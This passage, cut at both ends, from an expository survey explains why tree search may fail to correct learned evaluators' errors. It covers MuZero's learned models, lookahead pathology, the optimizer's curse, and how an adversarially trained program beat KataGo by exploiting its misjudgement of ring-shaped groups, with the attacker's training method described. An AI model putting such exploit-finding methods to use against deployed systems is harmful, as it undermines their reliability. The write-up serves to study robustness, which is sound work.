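Each overlooked move squares the wait, so the total wait grows doubly exponentially with the number of such moves. Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, derived the same kind of growth for UCT, which has no learned policy. They constructed a tree of depth D in which UCT's losses before it settles on the best line grow at least as fast as exp(exp(D)) if the bonus contains a square root, and faster still with the usual logarithmic bonus. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (2024) addresses the same problem for AlphaGo's search.

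These are worst cases, and as *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) points out, they don't explain why tree search plays Go well with the limited number of visits available during a game. The long waits arise when the policy is badly wrong several times along one line, but many of its errors are smaller. Even the small searches in the tournament by Ruoss and colleagues made AlphaZero much stronger than its policy alone, so they must have found many of the better moves that the policy missed.

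### Chess experts and the familiar move

Human players also tend to search where experience directs them. Psychologists call it the Einstellung effect when a familiar solution keeps people from finding a better one. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) demonstrated the effect in expert chess players who had already found one solution to a problem. The players said they were looking for a better one, but their eyes kept returning to the parts of the board that mattered for the first.

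Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tested when a familiar move keeps players from finding a better one. They tracked the eye movements of experts and novices on problems that had a familiar move in one part of the board and the best move in another. When the familiar move was good but not the best, the players who chose it kept looking at it throughout the trial, while the experts who found the best move gradually looked away from it. When the familiar move was a blunder, all the experts and most of the novices avoided it.

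The blunder results show that a player with a strong tendency to propose a move can still reject it if they can see that it is bad. The effect was most harmful when the familiar move was good, because examining it gave the player no reason to look elsewhere. Similarly, a tree search keeps visiting a move that has a high probability and a good average value.

The same experience also makes experts efficient. *Expert vs. novice differences in the detection of relevant information* compared experts, whose ratings averaged 2,238, with intermediate players, who averaged 1,786. Within their first five fixations, the experts looked more often at the pieces that mattered for the best move. Removing this bias from a player or a program would also remove that advantage.

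### How the search scores what it finds

Averaging over many visits reduces some errors in the value estimate but not others. Suppose each evaluation below a move has an independent random error with standard deviation σ, and all of them share an error b. The expected squared error of the average after n visits is

b² + σ²/n

With σ = 0.3 and b = 0.2, the typical error falls from 0.36 after one visit to 0.20 after 100, and further visits hardly reduce it.

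A shared error is harmless if it affects every alternative equally, because the ranking stays the same. It does damage when the network overrates the positions after one move but not those after another. The search can still avoid the error by reaching the end of the game, where the rules determine the result, or positions that no longer contain whatever the network misreads. An error about a formation that stays on the board for many moves, such as KataGo's misjudgement of ring-shaped groups of stones, can affect almost every position in a line of play.

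Examining every move might compensate for a biased policy. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues tried this in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) with MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that normally searches inside a learned model of its environment. They replaced its tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action regardless of the probability the policy assigns it. They also replaced the learned model with the real simulator, so the search saw the actual outcome of each action and relied on only one learned component, the value estimate.

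In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the player has five actions, so five visits are enough for the search to try each action once and pick the one with the highest value. This did much worse than following the policy without search.

Hamrick and colleagues suggest that the value estimate is least accurate after actions the policy rarely takes. This would make sense, because the network learns values from situations that its own play produced, which include few examples of what follows those actions. The policy and the value estimate would then share a blind spot, and a search that tried an unlikely action would reach a situation whose value the network estimates poorly. However, the experiment didn't measure value errors for each action. Another possible explanation is that the values of neighbouring positions in Sokoban differ so little that even ordinary errors rank them in the wrong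 order.

### How MuZero's learned model works

If a network computes the same internal state for two positions, it gives them the same move probabilities and the same value, even when they need different moves. AlphaZero has more chances to detect the difference, because it uses the rules to compute the exact board after every move, and the network processes that board from scratch. A few moves later, the network may compute different internal states for the positions that result.

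MuZero lacks these further chances. It has three learned functions:

- s⁰ = h(o) turns the observations o, such as the board or the screen, into a hidden state.
- (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ) takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state.
- (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ) gives the policy and value estimate for a hidden state.

The program encodes the real situation only once, at the root, and g produces everything below it. If h gives two situations the same hidden state, the predictions below them are identical for every sequence of actions, so more search inside the model cannot tell them apart.

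Schrittwieser and colleagues train all three functions together. They take a stretch of real play, encode its first situation, apply g to the next five actions that the program actually took, and compare the predictions with what happened. The quantity they minimise is

Σ [ℓ(u, r) + ℓ(z, v) + ℓ(π, p)] + λ‖θ‖²

where the sum runs over the starting point and the five steps, and ℓ measures the error of each prediction. The targets are the observed reward u, the later return z (in board games, the final result) and the move probabilities π from a search.

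This sum doesn't require the model to predict the next board or screen, or its hidden state to match the true state of the environment. Tree search doesn't need that information either, because its selection rule uses probabilities and average values, and the averages are computed from rewards and value estimates. A model that predicted probabilities, rewards and values correctly for every sequence of actions would produce the same search as a perfect simulator. The network therefore doesn't have to use capacity on irrelevant detail, but there is a risk because training corrects the model only on sequences that occurred in play.

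MuZero also lacks some checks that AlphaZero gets from the rules. It uses the rules to exclude illegal moves only at the root, and inside the tree it relies on the network to give them a low probability. The search doesn't stop when a game ends, so it can continue past checkmate and use the network's value estimate instead of the actual result.

None of this reduced MuZero's average strength in Go, where it slightly exceeded AlphaZero. Its learned model also performed as well as a perfect one in searches of up to ten seconds, about 100 times as long as in training. Across 57 Atari video games, the gains from search were much smaller and levelled off at around 100 visits, after which performance declined slightly. Schrittwieser and colleagues think the model was probably less accurate in Atari. A learned model can therefore support long searches, at least in situations that resemble the program's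 own games.

### Search in training, at test time and in new mazes

Hamrick and colleagues measured how much each use of search contributes to MuZero's performance on eight tasks, including 9×9 Go, Sokoban, Atari games and controlling simulated bodies. In the table, 0% is the score of an untrained policy and 100% that of the full program.

| Where the program used deep search | Median score |
| --- | --- |
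| Nowhere (one step of lookahead for training targets) | 46.7% |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| To compute training targets | 68.5% |
| For both purposes during training | 90.3% |
| For both, and to choose actions at test time | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search came through training. Search at test time raised the median by only about ten points, but it was crucial in Go and in Acrobot, where the program has to swing up a jointed pendulum. The median gain was small partly because many of the chosen tasks can be played well without looking far ahead.

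In a further test, which left out Go, Hamrick and colleagues gave the trained programs up to 625 visits per decision. The median score was 4.7 points lower with 625 visits than with the usual 10 to 50. Replacing the learned model with the real simulator raised scores by a median of only about two points over those with the usual number of visits. If false predictions had been the main obstacle, the simulator should have helped much more.

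They also trained programs on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of a simplified Pac-Man game and tested them on mazes of a different kind. Search in the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 visits, after which performance dropped sharply. Search with the real simulator helped more, especially for programs that had seen few mazes, but performance levelled off far below what training on the new mazes would have achieved. By 3,125 visits performance was falling even with the simulator, which suggests errors in the policy and value estimate.

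Hamrick and colleagues conclude that search in new situations suffers if the policy and value estimate don't generalise, and that a model may not be needed if they do. This leaves out intermediate cases, where a value estimate can be too poor to support good one-step choices but still good enough for accurate lookahead to help. The programs trained on few mazes seem to have been such a case, since the simulator helped them most.

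### MuZero's model away from its own policy

In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues measured the accuracy of MuZero's learned model. They trained 20 to 30 copies on each of three tasks: balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. For a given sequence of actions, they compared the total reward the model predicted with the total reward the real environment gave.

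The model's errors were close to zero over short horizons and grew with length, even for the program's own behaviour. They were also larger for action sequences the program was unlikely to choose. This pattern held throughout training when He and colleagues tested every sequence of eight actions in pole balancing and every sequence of four in the other two tasks. In pole balancing and landing, models saved early in training also misjudged the better policies that the program learned later. Search with such a model may miss a better policy because the model doesn't predict that it is better.

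One experiment tested how this affects search by replacing the policy's probabilities with equal ones and the value estimate with random play inside the model, so that the results would depend on the model's predictions. This unguided search failed completely in landing and Breakout. In pole balancing it worked somewhat, but far less well than the same search with the real environment.

With the policy's guidance restored, search in the learned model improved on the policy alone in pole balancing and landing, though much less than search in the real environment did. In Breakout it did no better than the policy alone. As the number of visits grew, unguided search in the real environment tended to catch up with guided search, but in the learned model the gap didn't close quickly. This suggests that more search can largely make up for poor proposals when the predicted consequences are accurate,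 but helps little when they are wrong.

He et al. propose that the policy keeps the search in the region where the model is accurate. They tested this in pole balancing after 2,000 training steps. When the policy guided the search, the search stayed closer to the policy's preferences, and the model made smaller errors on the sequences searched. This supports the explanation, but only for one simple task at one stage of training. If the explanation holds more widely, the policy's bias keeps the search from finding unusual solutions, but also from relying on false predictions about unusual actions.

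### What improved generalisation

If the representation limits what search can do, improving the representation should help. In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021), Anand, Walker and colleagues tested this on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels. They trained each program on 500 levels per game and tested it on new ones. They gave some versions of MuZero an extra training task, such as reconstructing the screen or predicting their own future hidden states.

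| Program | Average score on new levels |
| --- | --- |
| No model and no search | 0.36 |
| Learns a model but doesn't search with it | 0.45 |
| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero, also reconstructs the screen | 0.57 |
| MuZero, also learns to recognise which future screens follow from the present | 0.63 |
| MuZero, also predicts its own hidden states | 0.64 |

Learning a model without using it to search raised the score by 0.09, and searching with it added 0.05. The best additional training task added 0.14. MuZero searches both in training and at test time, so these figures don't isolate the effect of search at test time. But they suggest that much of the improvement on new levels came from what the network had learned to represent.

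Anand and colleagues also looked for information missing from MuZero's hidden states by training a separate network to reconstruct the screen from them. In the game Chaser, the current hidden state gave the precise position of the player's character, but the state predicted five steps ahead did not. When MuZero itself was also trained to reconstruct the screen, it kept track of the character. MuZero's usual training targets should in principle have been enough for it to learn everything that mattered to the game, but with those targets alone it missed a detail that a search would need.

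Varied training data mattered too. The additional tasks hardly helped with only 10 training levels, but they helped a great deal with 100 or more.

MuZero handled new goals less well than new levels. On Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks, it succeeded in 97.6% of attempts on ten training tasks but only 26.5% on new ones. The program without a model succeeded in 6.8% of attempts on the new tasks. Adding screen reconstruction did not improve MuZero's results further. As one explanation, Anand and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict rewards may learn mainly the features that matter for the training tasks, while a new task may depend on different features.

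### Failures of search and failures of scoring

Recent work on robots that plan from camera images has found ways to tell these failures apart. The learned model encodes an image as a set of features and predicts how they will change under a sequence of actions. A planner then searches for the sequence with the predicted outcome closest to an image of the goal. The cross-entropy method, a common way to do this, draws random sequences, keeps the best-scoring ones, draws new sequences around them and repeats. It needs no learned policy, so when it misses a good sequence, the cause is limited search rather than an inherited bias in the proposals.

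In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) analysed failed plans for tasks with a known solution. They counted a failure as a search failure if the model scored the known solution better than everything the planner had tried, and as a scoring failure otherwise. With one type of model, 29 of 34 failures in PushT, where the program pushes a T-shaped block to a target, were search failures, while all 67 failures in Meta-World were scoring failures.

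In Meta-World, the scoring rule worked well on images the robot actually reached. Jia and colleagues found that it separated successes from failures with an accuracy of 0.94, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they applied it to the model's predictions, its accuracy was 0.54, because the predicted outcomes were partly wrong.

A search four times as large raised successes in PushT from 62 to 70 out of 96, while successes in Meta-World went from 45 to 43 out of 112. The type of failure also depended on the quality of the model. When Jia and colleagues kept PushT and the planner the same but stored the model's parameters less precisely, most failures became scoring failures.

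Other experiments confirm that both kinds occur. According to *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026), a small search in a maze task had a successful sequence among its final candidates in 90.3% of episodes, but the best-scoring one succeeded in only 56.2%. In PushT, a larger search with the same scoring rule raised the success rate of a single plan from 12.5% to 67.4%. Planning can also fail with a perfect model. In *IMWM*, Gao, Han and colleagues (2026) replaced the learned predictions with the real environment, and the planner barely improved because its search was too limited. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) found that planning failed even with perfect predictions if the goal lay beyond the last step the planner simulated.

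*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) traced one blind spot to the training data for Wall, a task in which an agent has to move through a door into another room. In the released data, the images showed the agent moving two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions recorded only one. The model learned to underestimate movement by half, so the planner chose actions that were too large. Its final plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan in the same search had solved. Retraining the model on corrected positions reduced this to 5%.

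Pham and Bera (2026), in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, explain that a planner finds such errors because optimisation keeps returning to sequences that the model's error makes look better than they are. How often this matters varies widely. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. Seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved during the search, while the other six lost at most 8%.

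In Wall, the model's own score for a plan gave almost no indication of whether the plan would fail. Tian and colleagues corrected the planner without changing the model. They trained a small additional network to infer the sum of the actions between two successive states, and had the planner penalise plans whose actions disagreed with the states the model predicted for them. Success rose from 39% to 76%. The additional network learned from the same dataset as the model, and the images in that dataset showed the true movement. A system can therefore contain information that reveals its own errors, and search can use that information if the designers add a test based on it. This counts against the strongest version of the inheritance argument, which holds that nothing learned from the same data could correct the search.

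Acting in the real environment can supply evidence that the training data lacked. When Tian and colleagues let the program in Wall stop each search earlier and make a second plan after carrying out the first, it reached 88% without the additional network. In *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) update the model itself from the results of executed actions. Across several tasks, their method raised planning success by up to 22 percentage points over an earlier method of the same kind. Some of the error they corrected was specific to one episode, and carrying that correction into the next didn't help and sometimes did harm.

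## When looking further ahead makes judgement worse

Search can make a judgement worse than the network's first guess, even if the network has no blind spots and its errors are random. A deeper search can amplify these errors as it combines noisy evaluations over several levels of the tree. Comparing more options can also make the judgement worse, because picking the highest of many noisy scores favours options that the network has overrated.

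### Lookahead pathology

Around 1980, Dana Nau and D. F. Beal analysed mathematical models of game trees meant to explain why programs play better when they search deeper. In these models, deeper search made play worse. *Pathology on Game Trees* (Nau, 1980) described an infinite class of trees in which deeper search makes the decision more and more random. Researchers call this effect lookahead pathology.

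A small example shows how it arises. Suppose every position has two moves and there are no draws. The player to move loses if both moves lead to positions that the opponent wins, and otherwise wins. The search stops at the leaves, where the program judges each position to be a win or a loss. Each leaf is a win for the player to move with probability 0.618, independently of the others. The share of wins is then the same at every level, because the probability of a loss one level up is 0.618², which is 0.382. The program misjudges each leaf 10% of the time, again independently.

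After one step of lookahead, the program can make two kinds of error:

- If the position is lost, both moves lead to wins for the opponent, and the program must judge both correctly. It does so 81% of the time, so it wrongly sees a win 19% of the time.
- If the position is won, the program misses the win only when it rejects both moves. In 76% of won positions only one move wins, and the program misses it about 9% of the time. In the rest both moves win, and it misses both 1% of the time. The average is 7.1%.

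Weighted by how common lost and won positions are, these rates give an overall error of 11.7%, compared with 10% without search. Repeating the calculation for a second step, with starting error rates of 19% and 7.1% instead of 10%, gives an overall error of 14.1%.

The result is very different if all the leaves share one true value. Suppose the four leaves two steps ahead are all wins for the player at the root. The program misjudges each of the two positions in between if it misjudges either leaf below it, which happens 19% of the time. But it misjudges the root only if it gets both of those positions wrong, which happens 3.6% of the time (0.19²). If the four leaves are all losses, it misjudges each position in between 1% of the time and the root 2% of the time. Across both cases, the error at the root is 3.0%.

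| Steps of lookahead | Error at the root, independent leaves | Error at the root, leaves with one shared value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 11.7% | 12.1% |
| 2 | 14.1% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 19.3% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 39% | almost 0 |

When leaf values are independent, the true result often depends on a single position, so one mistake can reverse the verdict. A shared value reduces this risk because each position has others like it that can make up for a mistake. Looking one step ahead still does slightly more harm than good, because it makes one kind of error rarer and the other more common. Looking a second step ahead then sharply reduces the kind that had become more common.

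A program's play depends on whether it picks the right move. *Minimax Pathology and Real Number Minimax Model*, a 2004 paper, considers choices between a winning move and a losing one in a model of this type. As the search deepens, the chance of picking the wrong move approaches 50%, the same as choosing at random.

The argument for search depends on the model judging the positions at the end of the search, the leaves, better than it judges the original position. If the leaves are independent, it must judge them more than slightly better. Two steps of lookahead improve on a direct judgement with a 10% error rate only if the model misjudges fewer than about 7% of the leaves.

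### Why real games mostly escape

Beal, and separately Ivan Bratko and Matjaž Gams, concluded that minimax works in real games because neighbouring positions have similar values. A chess player who is a rook ahead is usually still ahead after a sensible move, so real games resemble the right-hand column of the table more than the left.

Another difference is that real games can end early. Abramson (2013), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, ran the same program with two evaluation functions. Deeper search made the program's decisions worse when the function detected wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not when it detected wins at various levels. A finished game has an exact value, so deeper search benefits from reaching more finished games.

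Luštrek (2008), in *Pathology in heuristic search*, found that a more realistic model of error is enough to remove the pathology. Beal's model has only wins and losses, and the program confuses them equally often at every depth. Luštrek gave positions graded values and added random noise to the program's estimates. Each move changes the value by a limited amount, so positions near a balanced root are also nearly balanced, while deeper ones may be clearly won or lost. Noise rarely makes a clearly won position look lost. The program therefore confuses wins and losses less often as it searches deeper, and this outweighs the amplification.

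*When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) brings these explanations together and identifies three factors that make pathology more likely: many moves per position, little similarity between nearby positions, and an evaluation with few distinct values. Luštrek's analysis explains how the number of moves and the coarseness of the evaluation interact. With b moves per position, each level of minimax keeps one value and discards b − 1, which removes the highest and lowest values from the tree. If the evaluation had few values to start with, only two may remain after a few levels, and Beal's model then applies.

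Nau and colleagues also tested real games: two chess endgames, a modified version of the seed-sowing game kalah, and the 8-puzzle, in which a single player slides numbered tiles. They found situations in all three where looking further ahead led to worse decisions. Pathology is therefore more common than researchers had thought, though still not typical. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, likewise describes it as infrequent in practice.

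Similarity between positions may not make deeper search more reliable when the evaluator is a trained network. The right-hand column of the table assumes that the four leaves share a true value but that the program misjudges each one independently. A network's errors may be shared too. If it misjudged all four leaves together 10% of the time, the error at the root would stay at 10% however deep the search went, so similarity would prevent pathology without improving the judgement.

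Deeper search can also make single-agent planning worse simply because the agent searches less often. Luštrek studied path-finding on maps from commercial computer games and found that pathology was common but weak. Part of the cause was that the program searched d steps ahead and then took d steps before searching again, so deeper searches were less frequent. *Look Ahead* (2026), which tests tree search for embodied agents, reports a similar result. A larger tree did best when the agent replanned often, but lost its advantage when the agent took more actions between searches.

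### Pathology in Monte Carlo tree search

These results mainly concern minimax. Monte Carlo tree search averages evaluations, which might keep it from amplifying errors. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) tested this with UCT, which has no learned policy.

They built artificial games in which every position is a win for one side or the other. If the player to move is losing, every move loses. If the player is winning, one randomly chosen move keeps the win, and each of the others loses it with probability γ, the critical rate. No mistake is possible when γ is 0, and every won position has exactly one winning move when γ is 1. The worked example with independent leaves is a game of this kind with γ = 0.76.

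To make the artificial evaluations realistic, Nguyen and Ramanujan collected the chess engine Stockfish 13's instant judgements of about 100,000 positions from each of two kinds of play. They then drew the evaluations from the distributions of these judgements for won and lost positions. They generated 500 games for each combination of settings and ran searches of between 10 and 100,000 visits.

With γ = 1, larger searches led to worse decisions regardless of the number of moves, the evaluation method or the exploration constant c. With γ = 0.9, this happened mainly when positions had many moves and UCT spread its visits widely. With γ = 0.5, it almost never happened. Minimax had the same problem on these games, particularly when γ was 0.7 or more.

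UCT had difficulty because it averaged over positions that no longer reflect the move being judged. For example, when γ = 1 and each position has two moves, the winning move leads to a won position and the losing move to a lost one. One level further down, the first player is winning in 100% of positions after the winning move and 50% after the losing move. At the next two levels the figures are 50% and 25%, then 75% and 62.5%. The gap halves at each level and is about 0.1 percentage points after ten levels. If the search spreads its visits evenly, most of them go to the deepest levels, so the averages for the two moves become nearly equal.

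Looking further ahead can make judgement worse even when the evaluations are perfect. Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that when γ = 1, a search of N visits becomes pathological if the constant c is at least √(N³ / (2 log N)). For 10,000 visits, that threshold is about 233,000, while the evaluations lie between 0 and 1. No practical program would use such a setting, but in the experiments pathology appeared at much lower values of c.

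It is unclear how far this carries over to real games. Nguyen and Ramanujan used Stockfish to estimate critical rates in chess, and 40–50% of the positions they sampled had a rate above 0.9. However, they counted any evaluation above zero as a win, so in a balanced position a trivial difference between two moves could count as decisive. UCT showed little sign of pathology in the older artificial games that had revealed it in minimax. A program such as AlphaZero concentrates its visits on moves that its policy prefers, which should reduce the harm from spreading them too evenly, but the experiments did not include a learned policy. Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend measuring how decisions change with the size of the search before relying on UCT in a new domain.

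### Traps in chess

Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, examined a related weakness of averaging in real chess positions. They define a trap as a move that lets the opponent force a win, and the trap's level as the number of moves the win takes, counting both sides. Black's capture of the rook in the earlier chess example is a level-3 trap because White mates three moves later.

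Such traps are common in chess, even among strong players. In 200 grandmaster games, about 12% of the positions reached after 47 moves (again counting both sides) contained a shallow trap. Ramanujan and colleagues argue that traps are rare in Go, where the result depends on territory across the whole board and the game seldom ends abruptly.

They then gave UCT as many positions to examine as minimax would need to find the trap. The results for one position at each level were:

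| Level of trap | UCT's value for its preferred move | UCT's value for the trap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 |

The correct value of every trap is −1. At levels 5 and 7, UCT could barely distinguish a forced loss from its preferred move.

UCT still generally missed the deeper traps when Ramanujan and colleagues started the search from the position after the losing move, so that every visit explored it. This ruled out too few visits to the trap as the reason. At level 3, the value fell quickly to −1. At level 5 and above, it generally stayed over −0.15, even when UCT searched ten times as many positions as minimax needed, although some runs found the level-7 trap. UCT spent nearly 70% of its time below the depth of the level-5 trap and nearly 95% below that of the level-7 trap, following promising lines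 much further than necessary.

Early endings therefore help minimax but can hurt UCT, because UCT averages results and its estimates change slowly when a single reply refutes a move. UCT's decisions then fail to improve within the time available, but they don't get worse with more search, so this isn't strictly pathology. A trained policy can help by identifying the refuting reply so that the search visits it early.

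### The optimizer's curse

Choosing the highest-scoring option can distort a judgement even without a search tree. Suppose a program scores several options and chooses the highest, and each score is the option's true value plus random noise. Even if the scores are right on average, the chosen option is likely to be one whose noise was positive. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the chosen option will on average turn out worse than its score.

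The effect grows with the number of options. If every option has a true value of 0 and the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the highest score averages 1.54 for 10 options, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. A program that took these scores at face value would rate the option chosen by a wider search more highly, even though it was no better.

Nothing is wrong with the choice itself in this example, because no option was better than any other. When the true values differ, picking the highest score is usually helpful. In their *Correction to* the paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give revised figures for three options whose true values are separated by varying amounts:

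| Separation between true values | Chance of choosing the best option | Average overestimate of the chosen option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

With a separation of 1, the program chooses the best option more than twice as often as it would by chance, yet still overestimates its choice by half a standard deviation. In a 2026 post also titled *The optimizer's curse*, the statistician Andrew Gelman likewise describes the curse as an overly optimistic estimate of a decision's outcome rather than a bad decision. This distinction holds when the program knows equally little about all the options and their scores are equally noisy.

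### When selection harms the choice

When some scores are noisier than others, a program that picks the highest-scoring option can make worse choices as it considers more options. Suppose a familiar option is truly worth 1 and the program scores it exactly, while unfamiliar options are worth 0 and their scores have noise with a standard deviation of 1. With one unfamiliar option, the program makes the wrong choice 16% of the time. With ten, it does so 82% of the time, and with 100, almost always.

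The inflated score can also distort choices further up a tree. For example, a planner might have to choose between a branch with one option and a branch with 100, where every option is worth 0. If it values each branch by its highest score, the second looks better by 2.51 on average. In a two-player game, the opponent's choices push the estimates in the other direction, which may offset some of the inflation, but a planner acting alone gets no such offset.

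Trained networks tend to produce uneven noise because they are less accurate on situations that were rare in training. *Improve Agents without Retraining* (2021) tested this by adding tree search to programs that already played Atari games better than humans, and found that search made them play worse. The paper attributes this to poor value estimates in situations that the original policy seldom reached. Over 200 episodes, in Breakout the error for other actions was 1.5 times as large as for the action the policy chose, and in Frostbite it was twice as large. A search that treats all these estimates as equally reliable favours actions that the network overrates. This may also have contributed to the failure of breadth-first search in Sokoban, described earlier.

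*The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports that adding a planner to a learning program called MR.Q significantly increased the program's overestimates of value and harmed its performance. But the planner also changed the training data. The network learned from actions chosen by the planner, while its training targets used values for actions chosen by its own policy, and the data no longer covered those actions well. The result therefore doesn't isolate the effect of selection at inference.

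In *Look Ahead*, a beam search that kept eight candidate plans did worse than one that kept fewer. One explanation in the paper is that a wider search exposes the agent to more altered actions that score well under its short-sighted scoring rule. When the system first checked the agent's default plan and searched only if it looked inadequate, the widest beam succeeded more often. The same risk arises when a learned judge picks one of many answers sampled from a language model.

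### Remedies and their limits

Averaging several independent scores for each option reduces the noise before selection. With four scores per option, the standard deviation halves, and the expected score of the best of 100 worthless options falls from 2.51 to 1.25, but scoring takes four times as much computation. Repeating the evaluation is useless if a network always returns the same score for the same input, so tree search has to average over different positions below each move. This doesn't remove any error those positions share.

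A program can instead shrink each score towards the value it would expect before seeing it. If true values vary around a mean m with variance τ², and the noise in a score has variance σ², the best estimate is

m + (score − m) · τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The noisier the score, the closer the estimate stays to m. Suppose m is 0 and τ² is 1. An option that scores 2.5 with a noise variance of 4 has an estimated value of 0.5, while one that scores 1.5 with a noise variance of 0.25 has an estimated value of 1.2. Shrinkage therefore reverses the ranking. If all the scores were equally noisy, shrinkage would correct the inflated estimate but leave the ranking unchanged.

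Smith and Winkler proposed Bayesian methods of this kind, as did Gelman and two colleagues in a 2007 paper. Gelman and his colleagues also considered the bootstrap, which uses simulated data to estimate the bias. Shrinkage works only if the program can estimate roughly how noisy each score is. With a trained network, the noise is hardest to estimate on unfamiliar inputs, where shrinkage matters most. If the network gives an unusual option a wrong score and a small noise variance, the program will barely shrink that score.

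Independent re-evaluation does not require an estimate of the noise. The program picks a winner using one set of scores, then scores it again with a different judge. In the example where every option is worth 0, the winner's second score averages 0, however many options were in the first round. Rescoring only the winner corrects the estimate of its value but does not improve the choice. To improve the choice, the program has to rescore a shortlist, and picking the option with the highest new score brings back a smaller version of the same bias.

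The second judge must also make different errors from the first. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8 and the same spread, the option the first judge rates highest among 100 worthless ones still gets an expected score of about 2.0 from the second. Two networks trained on the same data may well share that much error, and their agreement would then make a bad choice look confirmed.

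## How far search protects superhuman Go programs from a blind spot

KataGo's misjudgement of ring-shaped groups is an unusually direct test of whether search corrects a blind spot. The program is superhuman on average, people can easily understand the mistake, and researchers have tested the program with searches ranging from one visit to a billion.

### The ring that KataGo misjudges

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 points of a 19×19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the group comes off the board. A group is dead if its owner can no longer save it, even while its stones are still in place. A player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Each player then counts the points their stones occupy or surround. An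 empty area that borders both colours counts for neither player.

In the attack on KataGo, KataGo's stones form a ring, or cyclic group, around a small group of the attacker's stones. The attacker slowly encloses the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the stones inside it, which have few liberties and no way out. Instead it plays elsewhere until the attacker fills the ring's last liberty, captures the whole ring and wins the game.

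Wang and colleagues describe a typical game, in which KataGo used 1,600 visits per move. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before the tenth move. At move 20 the attacker began a small square group that looked dead by normal standards, and from move 74 the attacker spent more than 100 moves surrounding the ring of KataGo's stones around that group. KataGo could have saved the ring until move 189, with moves that a player with a few months' experience might have found. In games like this one, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often falls only one move before it loses the ring.

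The ring itself seems to trigger the error. Wang and colleagues took a position from a real game and broke the ring by changing the colour of one stone. This didn't change the best next move or which groups would survive, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently.

### How the attacker learned

The attacker is a Go program with a much smaller network than KataGo's. It started with random parameters and trained by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's parameters.

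The attacker also uses tree search. It selects its own moves in the tree by the usual rule, but samples KataGo's moves from KataGo's policy. This predicts KataGo accurately when KataGo plays without search, and less accurately the more KataGo searches. A slower version of the attacker runs KataGo's full search for each of KataGo's turns in the tree.

Wang and colleagues started the attacker against an early version of KataGo without search, because an attacker that loses every game to a superhuman opponent learns little about winning. Whenever it won often enough, they moved it on to a stronger version, and by the end it was facing searches of 131,072 visits. The whole process used 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

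The attacker never became a good Go player. A novice on the research team beat it with either colour, and after more than 2,300 games on a public Go server, its rank settled at about 17 kyu, a novice's level. It therefore beats KataGo by exploiting a particular weakness.

People can exploit the same weakness. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, and beat both KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each searched with 100,000 visits per move.

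### An exploit that search stops and one that it doesn't

The first attacker that Wang and colleagues trained used a different trick. It secured one corner and scattered stones over the rest of the board. KataGo treated the scattered stones as dead and passed, apparently because it evaluated its position as far ahead. The attacker then passed too, which ended the game. The rules that KataGo had trained on don't remove such stones before scoring, so KataGo got no points for most of its territory and lost. After its last move, KataGo had predicted an average winning margin of about 135 points, but it lost by 86.

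This passing exploit won all 160 test games against the network without search. When KataGo made 8 visits per move, the attacker's win rate fell to 15%. An attacker that modelled KataGo's search exactly won 88% of games at 8 visits but only 8% at 16, and the exploit failed from 32 visits on. Search exposes the trick easily because the refutation is short. After KataGo passes, the attacker's pass ends the game, and KataGo has lost under the rules.

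Wang and colleagues then changed KataGo's code so that it couldn't pass while passing might still affect the result. This defeated the first attacker completely. When they trained a new attacker against the modified program, it discovered the cyclic exploit, which also worked against the unmodified KataGo:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
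| No search | 1,000 | 100% | 99.6–100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% | 96–98% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% | 69–91% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% | 58–84% |

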